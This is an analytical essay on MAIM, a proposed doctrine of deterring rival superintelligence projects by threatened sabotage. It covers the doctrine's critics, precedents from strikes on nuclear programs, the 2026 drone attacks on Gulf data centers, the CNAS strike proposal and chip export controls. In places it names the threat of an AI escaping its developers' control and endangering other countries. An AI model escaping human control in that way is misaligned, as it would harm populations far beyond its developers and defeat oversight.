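Within about a week of the plan's publication, three RAND researchers objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a threat to sabotage another country's AI development is "unilateral and coercive" (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a phrase that Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. No international rule forbids a country to train a large AI model, and a state that attacks such a project is starting a fight over something the other side has not yet done and may never do.

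Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this misidentifies the aggressor. The state pursuing total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, and rivals who threaten its project are trying to preserve a balance of power. If the project might also let that state escape nuclear retaliation, a rival that allows it to finish may lose its nuclear deterrent, the only protection its population has. The state would also be risking everyone else's survival, because an AI that escaped its control would endanger other countries. On this view, pursuing dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, and sabotage would be a proportionate response.

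They concede that most people do not see AI development this way yet, but they expect norms to adjust to strategic facts, as they did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

This reply is strong if everyone can see that a state is bidding for dominance. In practice, the accused will be an American or Chinese company that says it is building a product. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to compete hard in AI, so they need to distinguish competing from bidding for dominance. They mostly draw the line at the recursion, but Hendrycks and Khoja write that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. A Chinese official who believed everything in their essay could conclude that American industry was already preparing an act of war.

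Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had written down a doctrine. Without MAIM, they argue, frightened governments would still have cyber forces and missiles, but no agreed escalation ladder, no inspections and no practice in talking about the problem. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

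This is probably the best argument for MAIM, and it shifts the dispute to what governments would do without the doctrine. In early 2026, Mazarr judged that neither side seemed to see the contest as a countdown to strategic defeat. If he is right, teaching officials to see a rival's AI research as a mortal threat could create the fear that the ladder is supposed to manage. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would be reckless to rely on that calm, because analysts in both countries already know the arguments. Both views could be right at different times, since the doctrine might be useful once governments are afraid, even if it would be provocative before then.

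### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that MAIM gives a state much reason to stop its program. The state loses the program whether it gives it up or carries on and is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Let G be the gain from finishing first, C what the state loses by trying and d the chance that sabotage stops the project. The state carries on if

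(1 − d)G > C.

If G is 100 and C is 5, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter anyone. Abecassis doubts that it could. Developers keep saved copies of a model during training and can go back to one after an attack, and other facilities can take over from those that an attack destroys. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. Wildeford and Delaney make the same point about rebuilding and moving, and they expect companies to depend less on particular sites as training methods improve. (How long different kinds of attack might delay a program is a separate question.)

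The MIRI essay applies the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that the forbidden project will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. If sabotage can only delay a project, denial is too weak and the attacker has to threaten punishment, which means hitting things other than the project. In the calculation, a 30-point increase in C lowers the required success rate from 95 to 65 percent. But those 30 points consist largely of the risk of a wider war, which MAIM is supposed to avoid.

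Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. States could aim their threats at the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, rather than slower ones. A rival that pressed on would have to spend heavily on defenses, which would slow its research. Its refusal to negotiate or accept inspections would also reveal its intentions.

The suggestion about slower methods answers Rehman and colleagues better than it may seem to. Their objection assumes that a state must choose between a threatened program and no program. Suppose a state can keep a slower program worth 40, safe from attack, if it avoids a recursion. Racing then has to beat 40 instead of zero, so sabotage needs to succeed only 55 percent of the time to deter racing, down from 95 percent. The threat therefore becomes much more effective if rivals can be trusted to leave the slower program alone. Rivals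 would have to promise this, but that promise is easier to keep than one about how to use superintelligence.

The threat of sabotage is also hard to make credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders planning to sabotage an American project would have to consider that, and might prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might also be able to prevent the attack.

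Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, so they need no new doctrine to begin. They add that sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that early attacks warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer that cannot tell a foreign attack from a faulty power supply learns nothing about where the line is, so a state has to choose at each step between concealing its role and sending a warning.

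### Knowing when to act

A red line is a limit whose crossing triggers a response. Nuclear deterrence has an unusually clear one, the launch of nuclear weapons, but AI improves in small steps. A country could approach fully automated AI research by automating a little more of the work each month, and its rivals might never find a moment that justified an attack.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how American spies could misjudge China's progress. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new way of designing models and do nothing while China pulled away. Progress from better algorithms is especially easy to miss. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025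 with a model it had built at much lower cost than American ones.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that 10 of 200 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that an intelligence service correctly judges 90 percent of both the dangerous projects and the harmless ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 dangerous projects but also 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous projects are rare and the evidence is imperfect.

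Arnold also thinks that spying could make matters worse. An agent with access to a laboratory to monitor its progress can also steal its secrets, and the target cannot easily tell which the agent is doing. Each side would have a reason to spread false reports that its program was going badly. And if each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to success, each has a reason to attack first. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Mazarr, foresee "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

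Inspections might solve this problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this argument circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only through those inspections. It would have to threaten something else, such as the rival's other industries, until the rival let inspectors in, which looks a lot like blackmail.

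Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but it is still more careful than if it expected no response.

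The examples only partly apply to AI. Both sides can see a blackout or an aircraft over Estonia, and only the strength of the victim's response is unclear. With AI, a government may not know whether the event has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to gather evidence and talk. Abecassis thinks it might take much less time and considers a recursion about as late as a red line could be. He would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Those are easier to watch, but a line there would also delay useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that inspections could support earlier lines if a recursion turned out to be too late.

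### What happens when the quiet options run out

The safety of the escalation ladder depends on its lower steps, spying and sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how these could stop working. AI companies may use large numbers of AIs to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and governments may guard the most important projects much more closely. Missiles would then be the only threat left. A government that wrongly believed a particular data center was training its rival's best model might fire on it and risk a nuclear war.

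The simplified model of preventive war gave the same result, and it explains why Hendrycks and colleagues don't want states to harden their projects against sabotage. They ask each country to leave its rivals gentler ways to interfere, so that nobody has to resort to violence.

Perhaps no country would leave its AI projects open to sabotage for long. Barnett and Scher point out that security under such a regime would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models and weak enough to let rival states see and sabotage them. A company can't easily build defenses that the Chinese government can breach but terrorists can't. They also worry that victims would fix the weakness each attack exploited, until no usable method of sabotage remained. Comparing four possible futures, they rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high, the same rating they give to an American government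 project to win the AI race.

A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that a state could keep rivals' data centers vulnerable by threatening to attack any large underground one during construction. Construction is easier to see than training, but under this policy a state could use force years earlier, before anyone knows what the data center will be used for.

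Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence. It would give researchers more time to work on controlling AI, and a race without deterrence would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation. They say they can't determine whether deterrence or such a race is more dangerous.

### Where the sides disagree

Delaney reduces the argument for MAIM to three claims and gives his own estimate for each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country that feels threatened:

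- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as a forecast.

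Mazarr mainly disputes the expectation of disempowerment. He thinks superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will give anyone absolute dominance. Wildeford and Delaney focus on the attack, and think leaders may be too cautious, uncertain or attached to existing norms to order one. Abecassis and the RAND critics are more doubtful that a state would back down, since the prize is enormous and sabotage may only delay it. Hendrycks and Khoja defend every step of the argument, and do not believe a state would pursue dominance whatever the risk if it expected the response they describe.

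Delaney's numbers also imply a 42 percent chance that China carries out serious attacks, and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Most of the risk of war comes from that second case, although the United States might avoid war by moving its work to protected sites and continuing there. Making China more willing to attack increases the risk of war unless something also makes the United States more willing to back down.

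Delaney suggests that China would have to accept limits on its own AI to keep the United States from escalating. Americans don't much want to dominate the world and strongly want to avoid nuclear war, so a mutual slowdown could appeal to them. If China attacked American data centers while rushing to build its own, the United States would probably escalate. MAIM therefore looks most likely to keep the peace if it is used to enforce an agreement, and most likely to start a war if one side uses it to catch up.

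Some people might accept a substantial risk of war anyway. Delaney compares three futures: sabotage escalates to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead. Someone who thinks developers will almost certainly lose control of superintelligence without a long pause has reason to prefer MAIM even if it involves some military strikes, but anyone who thinks control is fairly easy, or that a nuclear winter would be unimaginably bad, has reason to oppose it. Supporters of MAIM would put data centers in remote places and leave some gaps in their security, while opponents would harden the data centers and promise severe retaliation.

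### Reception since 2025

There is no public sign that Washington or Beijing has adopted MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues have not issued a substantially new version in 2026, so the September 2025 reply by Hendrycks and Khoja remains the fullest restatement. It has the fairly modest goal of holding off destabilizing projects for some years until states can move to a system they can verify. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still cited the 2025 proposal and its 2025 critics as opposing views.

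Some of the RAND critics have since moved toward protecting AI infrastructure. Mazarr proposes restraint and resilience instead of threats, and Frelinger and Mueller want the AI ecosystem to be able to withstand an attack. Both proposals would reduce some of the vulnerabilities that MAIM depends on.

In some American security research, "AI deterrence" means something quite different. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise uses the term for efforts to reduce hostile actions against American AI assets. Under such a policy, the United States would try to deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on, among other hostile acts.

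## Would states strike a rival's data centers?

No government has yet attacked a data center to stop a rival from building AGI. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, because those programs could also give one country a frightening new kind of power. Governments have often considered such attacks but rarely carried them out.

### The record of attacks on nuclear programs

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and American leaders knew that the Soviet Union wanted its own. This resembles the case that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, in which a country wants to preserve a monopoly. Some Americans wanted to use force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country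 became a threat. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

The United States held back partly because an attack probably would not have worked. It had only 13 bombs in mid-1947. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make the country surrender. American leaders also thought they had time. In July 1949 the CIA's best guess was that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

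But Washington also held back when it was much stronger. By 1953 it had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and a large lead. President Eisenhower wondered in a memo that September whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had formally rejected preventive war. This is good evidence against the idea that a leader who fears a rival's rise will eventually attack.

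China was a more tempting target because it was weaker and had no bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, but American officials went on to study air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

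Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most important study, in April 1964. He thought an attack might shut down China's known nuclear facilities for perhaps four to five years. But he doubted that American intelligence had found all of them, and asked how the world would react if the United States bombed China and China tested a bomb anyway. He also argued that a few Chinese weapons would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test than make an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb on October 16. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and were surprised that it used uranium, so they had indeed missed an important part of the program.

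The planner's argument about the balance of power disputed that a Chinese bomb would be decisive. Kennedy had feared that it would transform world politics, and officials became less interested in bombing China as they came to doubt that it would.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991. Critics reply that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb because French technicians and international inspectors were watching it. After the strike, Iraq began a much larger secret program to enrich uranium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting toward a weapon without a firm plan until the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit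 to one. *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann's study of whether bombing slows proliferation, cites Dan Reiter and Richard Betts, who both doubt that the strike was as successful as it seemed.

The critics are right that Iraq's effort grew. It is harder to say whether the strike brought Iraq closer to a bomb, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor had a better result. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild, perhaps partly because Israel kept quiet and let Syria deny that it had lost anything.

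Iran had a bigger program and better-protected sites. Israel began bombing them on June 13, 2025, and nine days later American aircraft dropped 14 of their largest conventional bombs on two enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set the program back by months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, so the first campaign had at most postponed the problem.

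Governments have also targeted the people who build weapons. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* describes a data set of scientists whom foreign governments captured, threatened, injured or killed. It covers nine nuclear programs and at least four attacking countries, with the United States and Israel allegedly responsible for the most attacks. AI development also depends on a fairly small number of experts, so a government that found data centers too hard to attack might consider targeting researchers instead.

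### What carries over to a nuclear-armed rival

The main statistical study of when states attack nuclear programs, Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), supports the warning about belief. It covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states are more likely to do so when they believe the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Contrary to earlier arguments, neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter them.

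"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" measures how threatening a nuclear program looks to another country using three factors: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country that wants the bomb, and conflicting foreign policies. From the American point of view, China meets all three, with the Korean War as the history of violent conflict. From the Chinese point of view, an American AI project would meet the first and the third.

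However, the study covers attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. An attacker could expect missiles, terrorism or a conventional war in return, but not the loss of its own cities. The finding that retaliation does not deter is therefore weak evidence about an attack on China or the United States. The closest historical case is from 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union did not attack, although it was far stronger and China had only a small nuclear arsenal.

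The data also combine attacks with plans that governments considered and dropped. That makes sense for a study of motives, but counting both would overstate how often frightened governments use force. The United States, for example, considered attacking China's nuclear program and then let China test.

AI programs are harder to identify than nuclear ones. Enriching uranium takes specialized plants and leaves radioactive traces. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, contrasts this with AGI, which needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which are all found at dozens of facilities around the world. An attacker could easily find large Chinese data centers but would struggle to know which one mattered. Johnson's 1964 question of what happens if the attacker misses something is therefore even harder to answer for AI.

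Bombing a working reactor can spread radioactive material, which gave Israel a reason to strike Osirak before it started up. An attack on a data center is more tempting because it carries no such risk, even once the center is running, and at night it might kill few people. A government could persuade itself that it was destroying expensive equipment, and that nobody would start a nuclear war over that.

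### The attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026

Physical attacks on data centers were mostly hypothetical until the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and took direct hits. The third was in Bahrain, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* quotes Amazon as saying that the drone there struck close to the building.

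Amazon divides each region of its cloud service into availability zones, groups of data centers that are supposed to fail independently. The attack took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline at once, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing firm Careem reported outages, and Amazon waived its March charges in the region.

Iran and the United States attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, according to Egypt Independent. The attacks included an American strike on an Iranian site and a second Iranian attack, with missiles, on an Amazon facility in Bahrain. By July 12, DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026) had reported that both sides had struck commercial data centers.

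Iran's Revolutionary Guard said the facilities supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. One reason to doubt this, cited in an article from Georgia Tech, is that American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on its bases unless they have special authorization. But Amazon's cloud runs the unclassified version of the Claude model that the American military uses. A foreign government cannot easily tell which buildings are used for military work, and it may not care in wartime.

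Iran seems to have had an economic aim beyond disabling computers. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that it tried to make investors hesitate about building AI infrastructure in the Emirates, and failed. The Strategist, an Australian security publication, says the damage was limited because cloud companies copy data across several sites and can move work between them. The services that kept running were therefore the best distributed rather than the best fortified.

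This is only partly reassuring for an AI developer. A bank's website can run almost anywhere, but training a frontier model requires a very large number of chips working closely together. A company that loses its biggest site may have nowhere comparable to move the work. It can resume training from a saved copy, but more slowly.

Iran's attacks in the Gulf broke any taboo against striking data centers, but they hit American property in countries that have no nuclear weapons. CSIS's *What Are the Unintended Consequences of the U.S.-Iran Conflict* describes a contrasting case. Ukraine moved its national data abroad early in Russia's invasion. Russia destroyed civilian infrastructure inside Ukraine but did not attack data centers in neighboring NATO countries, probably because doing so would have risked war with a nuclear alliance.

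In *Data Center Warfare*, published by the Modern War Institute in June 2026, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars write that most American and Chinese data centers will be inside their own country's borders, where only the most aggressive strategic attacks could reach them. But companies are putting more of their computing into enormous campuses. If much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen of these, Vogt and Kollars write, planners will have to protect them from sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes.

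In a crisis between the United States and China, the first data centers attacked would probably be American ones in third countries. Attacking them would look less like an attack on the United States itself, but it would also do less to stop AGI if companies kept their most important training at home.

### The CNAS report and the reaction

On August 27, 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who is deputy director of its Indo-Pacific program. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or soon will in order to examine how it might change the US rivalry with China. He argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail.

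One of CNAS's nine recommendations is to hold a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The list also includes diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress toward AGI, but none of the nine recommendations calls for bombing.

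Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes writes in the body of the report that the country behind in the race could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also considers strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese system, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. An article on the French site Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his judgment that this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

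Stokes went a little further at an online event on September 3. He said the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to how policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons and used the science to work out policy. The South China Morning Post covered the event and the report in one story, which spread quickly.

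Later accounts dropped important qualifications from the report. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presents a proposal to study strikes as a proposal to carry them out. Wilkins's article opens by describing Stokes's idea as simply bombing the data centers. It also says the report assumes that AGI is inevitable, when the report only supposes, for the sake of the analysis, that AGI is coming.

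Still, the critics were responding to a real suggestion. An American analyst with government experience had publicly suggested preparing for a possible preventive strike on a nuclear power. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, replied that a strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed countries. He called it the height of recklessness to bomb data centers because of how China might or might not use them in the future.

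This is a good objection to a strike but a weaker one to an exercise. Stokes acknowledges that strikes could lead to general war, and officials who rehearse a strike might learn how few targets they could identify and how badly it could end. The 1964 exercise had roughly that effect, when officials studied an attack on China and decided against it. But they studied it in secret, and a public discussion can frighten the other side without teaching anyone much.

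Chinese commentators did take it seriously. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), published by 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Montreal that also carried Hartung's remarks, was fairly careful. It noted that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argued that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere. In *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), the Shanghai outlet 看看新闻 interviewed a local AI researcher, Peng Jiahao, under a headline that attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety.

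Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, gave the harshest answer on September 4. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (胡, 2026), he argues that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He says it should first hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific. Hu thinks this would not be enough, so he also wants China to strike targets in the United States, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. He adds that China should have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible.

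Hu wrote as a private citizen and noted that officials on both sides avoid talking about such a showdown. His reasoning is ordinary deterrence. He thinks Washington might attack if it believed it could destroy the data centers and that China would not hit back, so he wants to convince Washington that China would. He says he does not want war and that firmness makes it less likely.

His threat against regional targets is quite plausible. The missiles aimed at the United States raise a different problem, because American officers who saw an intercontinental missile rising from China could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear and would have about half an hour to decide what to do. Hu's plan could therefore turn an exchange of conventional strikes into a nuclear war even if Chinese leaders wanted to avoid one. It also gives an American planner a reason to attack Chinese missiles at the same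 time as the data centers.

Hu also treats Stokes as speaking for a wider circle in Washington, noting that he has worked in government and may return to it. Stokes probably did not intend to send a message to Beijing, but a Chinese official who already suspected that the United States would use force to stay ahead could now quote him discussing that option.

### How much time a strike would buy

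If a government attacked anyway, one rough estimate from the debate over sabotage is that physical attacks would delay a rival's AI program by one to five years. Nobody has tested this on an AI program, and the range is wide because the delay depends on what the attacker destroys and what the victim can replace.

An attack on a country's data centers would have a more lasting effect if it also reduced the supply of new chips. In an invented example, a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys part of it. If factories and foreign suppliers keep delivering as planned, the country soon replaces its losses, because the next year's planned deliveries equal its entire stock before the attack. If the attack reduces deliveries by the same proportion as the stock, the stock resumes doubling from its lower level, and recovery takes much longer.

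| Share of chips destroyed | Years to recover if deliveries continue as planned | Years to recover if the stock resumes doubling from what is left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 97% | 1.0 | 5.1 |

In this example, a delay of one to five years requires the attacker to destroy between half and nearly all of the country's chips and to cut off the supply of new ones. Destroying even 97 percent of the chips delays the country by only about a year if deliveries continue. An attacker who wanted a long delay would therefore have to hit chip factories, power equipment and ports as well as data centers, and such a campaign would look like an ordinary war. Data centers also take time to rebuild, so recovery could be slower than the middle column suggests.

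Destroying half of a large country's chips would also be difficult. The American attack on Iran in June 2025 used seven stealth bombers against two enrichment plants, after Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defenses. China has far better defenses and many more sites, some of them deep inland. Once it expected an attack, it could also spread its chips among a larger number of smaller buildings. This would make training less efficient, but the loss would shrink as training methods improve.

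A damaged data center can lose its power, as happened in the Gulf, or its cooling while many of its machines remain usable. The victim could move those machines elsewhere. The attacker would have to strike again to stop this, and would need good intelligence about where they had gone.

The victim's government could also take over the surviving chips. In peacetime a country's AI chips belong to many companies, which use most of them to serve customers. Suppose the leading AGI project has a tenth of the chips, and an attack destroys 80 percent of the country's total. If the government then gives every surviving chip to the project, the project has twice as many as before. In practice the chips would be of different types and in different places, so the project would gain less. But an estimate of the damage to a country's data centers can still greatly exaggerate the damage to its most important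 project.

A strike cannot destroy what researchers already know, and they can keep copies of their models almost anywhere. They might also get more money and freedom afterwards, as Iraqi scientists did after Osirak. CNAS doubts that AGI is yet the main goal of China's AI community, so extra support would matter especially there. An attack by the United States, the country that knew most about AGI, would be very strong evidence that AGI was worth fighting a war over.

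Delaying a rival by a year or two could still be valuable. If the United States and China were only months apart, a one-year delay would change who was ahead, and a government that feared losing control of AI might use the time for safety research or negotiations. But retaliation could delay the attacker's own program too, which would reduce its gain. If China destroyed a similar share of American computing in return, both countries would reach AGI later and neither would have gained on the other. They would also be at war, and each would have much more reason to fear what the other would do with AGI.

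## Do sweeping chip export controls raise the risk of conflict?

A strike on a rival's data centers delays the rival for long only if it also stops new chips from arriving. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit China's supply through export controls, which legally restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Critics fear that the controls could make war more likely by convincing Chinese leaders that the United States means to keep China behind permanently.

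### What the controls cover and how they have changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. Companies must apply for a license to ship a controlled item, and the bureau announces in advance how it will judge applications. It almost always denies applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve them under "case-by-case review."

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the rules work. Some cover the most powerful AI chips, the fast memory used with them, and the machines and software for making advanced chips. Others apply to particular buyers, such as the Chinese companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The U.S. government can also block exports to China of chips made in Taiwan or machines made in the Netherlands if American technology went into producing them.

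The first version of the controls, issued on October 7, 2022, barred American designers such as Nvidia from selling China their best AI chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls it a landmark in US-China relations. Nvidia responded by slowing the connection between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, just under the limit. DeepSeek used one of these modified chips, the H800. A year later the US extended the controls to cover the modified chips, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

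| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for top AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New thresholds that cover Nvidia's modified chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory and more tools; 140 more Chinese entities listed | Tighter |
| January to May 2025 | A worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration then declined to enforce | Tighter, then looser |
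| April to August 2025 | A license requirement for the H20, then approval in return for 15 percent of proceeds | Tighter, then looser |
| September to November 2025 | Extension of the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates, then a one-year suspension | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

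The Bureau of Industry and Security now measures chips mainly by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, while the newer B200 scores about 36,000. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the line for case-by-case review at 21,000, so China may get the H200 but not the B200. The revision loosened controls but was still meant to preserve an American lead, and it capped sales of each chip to China at half of what American customers receive.

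The US government collects 25 percent on these sales. The legality of this fee is unclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), because the export control law forbids fees in connection with licenses. The fee also sends Beijing a confusing signal, since selling exemptions suggests that Washington does not expect the chips to decide the balance of power.

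On November 16, 2026, the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been legally renting Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, because the law covered chip sales but not remote use. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), data centers abroad that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies now have 90 days to obtain licenses or face future restrictions. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need licenses, except those going to American companies' own data centers there.

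### Two reasons for the same controls

One reason to control chips is to keep them out of particular weapons and military systems. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) explains that this was much of the official case before 2022, along with keeping a limited lead in technologies with military uses.

There is good evidence that the Chinese military wants American chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, some of which request American-designed chips or DeepSeek's models, which depend on such chips. The military wants AI for drone swarms, targeting and wartime planning. But some military uses, particularly recognizing objects in images, don't need advanced chips, so Bresnick does not expect controls to stop all of China's military AI.

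The other reason is to stay ahead in AI generally. Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan abandoned the "sliding scale" under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). His new goal was "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*), which he justified by the importance of chips to many other technologies. He did not mention AGI, and someone could share his goal without expecting it.

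Dario Amodei of Anthropic did connect the goal to AGI in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and wrote that building it would take millions of chips. He argued that the United States and China would both have such AI unless China was unable to get the chips. In that case only the United States and its allies would have it, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI can help build better AI.

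This argument depends on AGI arriving soon and on an early lead being decisive. If AGI were due in 2045, China would have two decades to build its own chip industry, and blocking Nvidia's sales in 2025 would matter much less. If a two-year lead brought no lasting advantage, blocking those sales might not be worth the retaliation. Amodei hedged about how long the lead would last, and said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the medical and economic benefits of AI.

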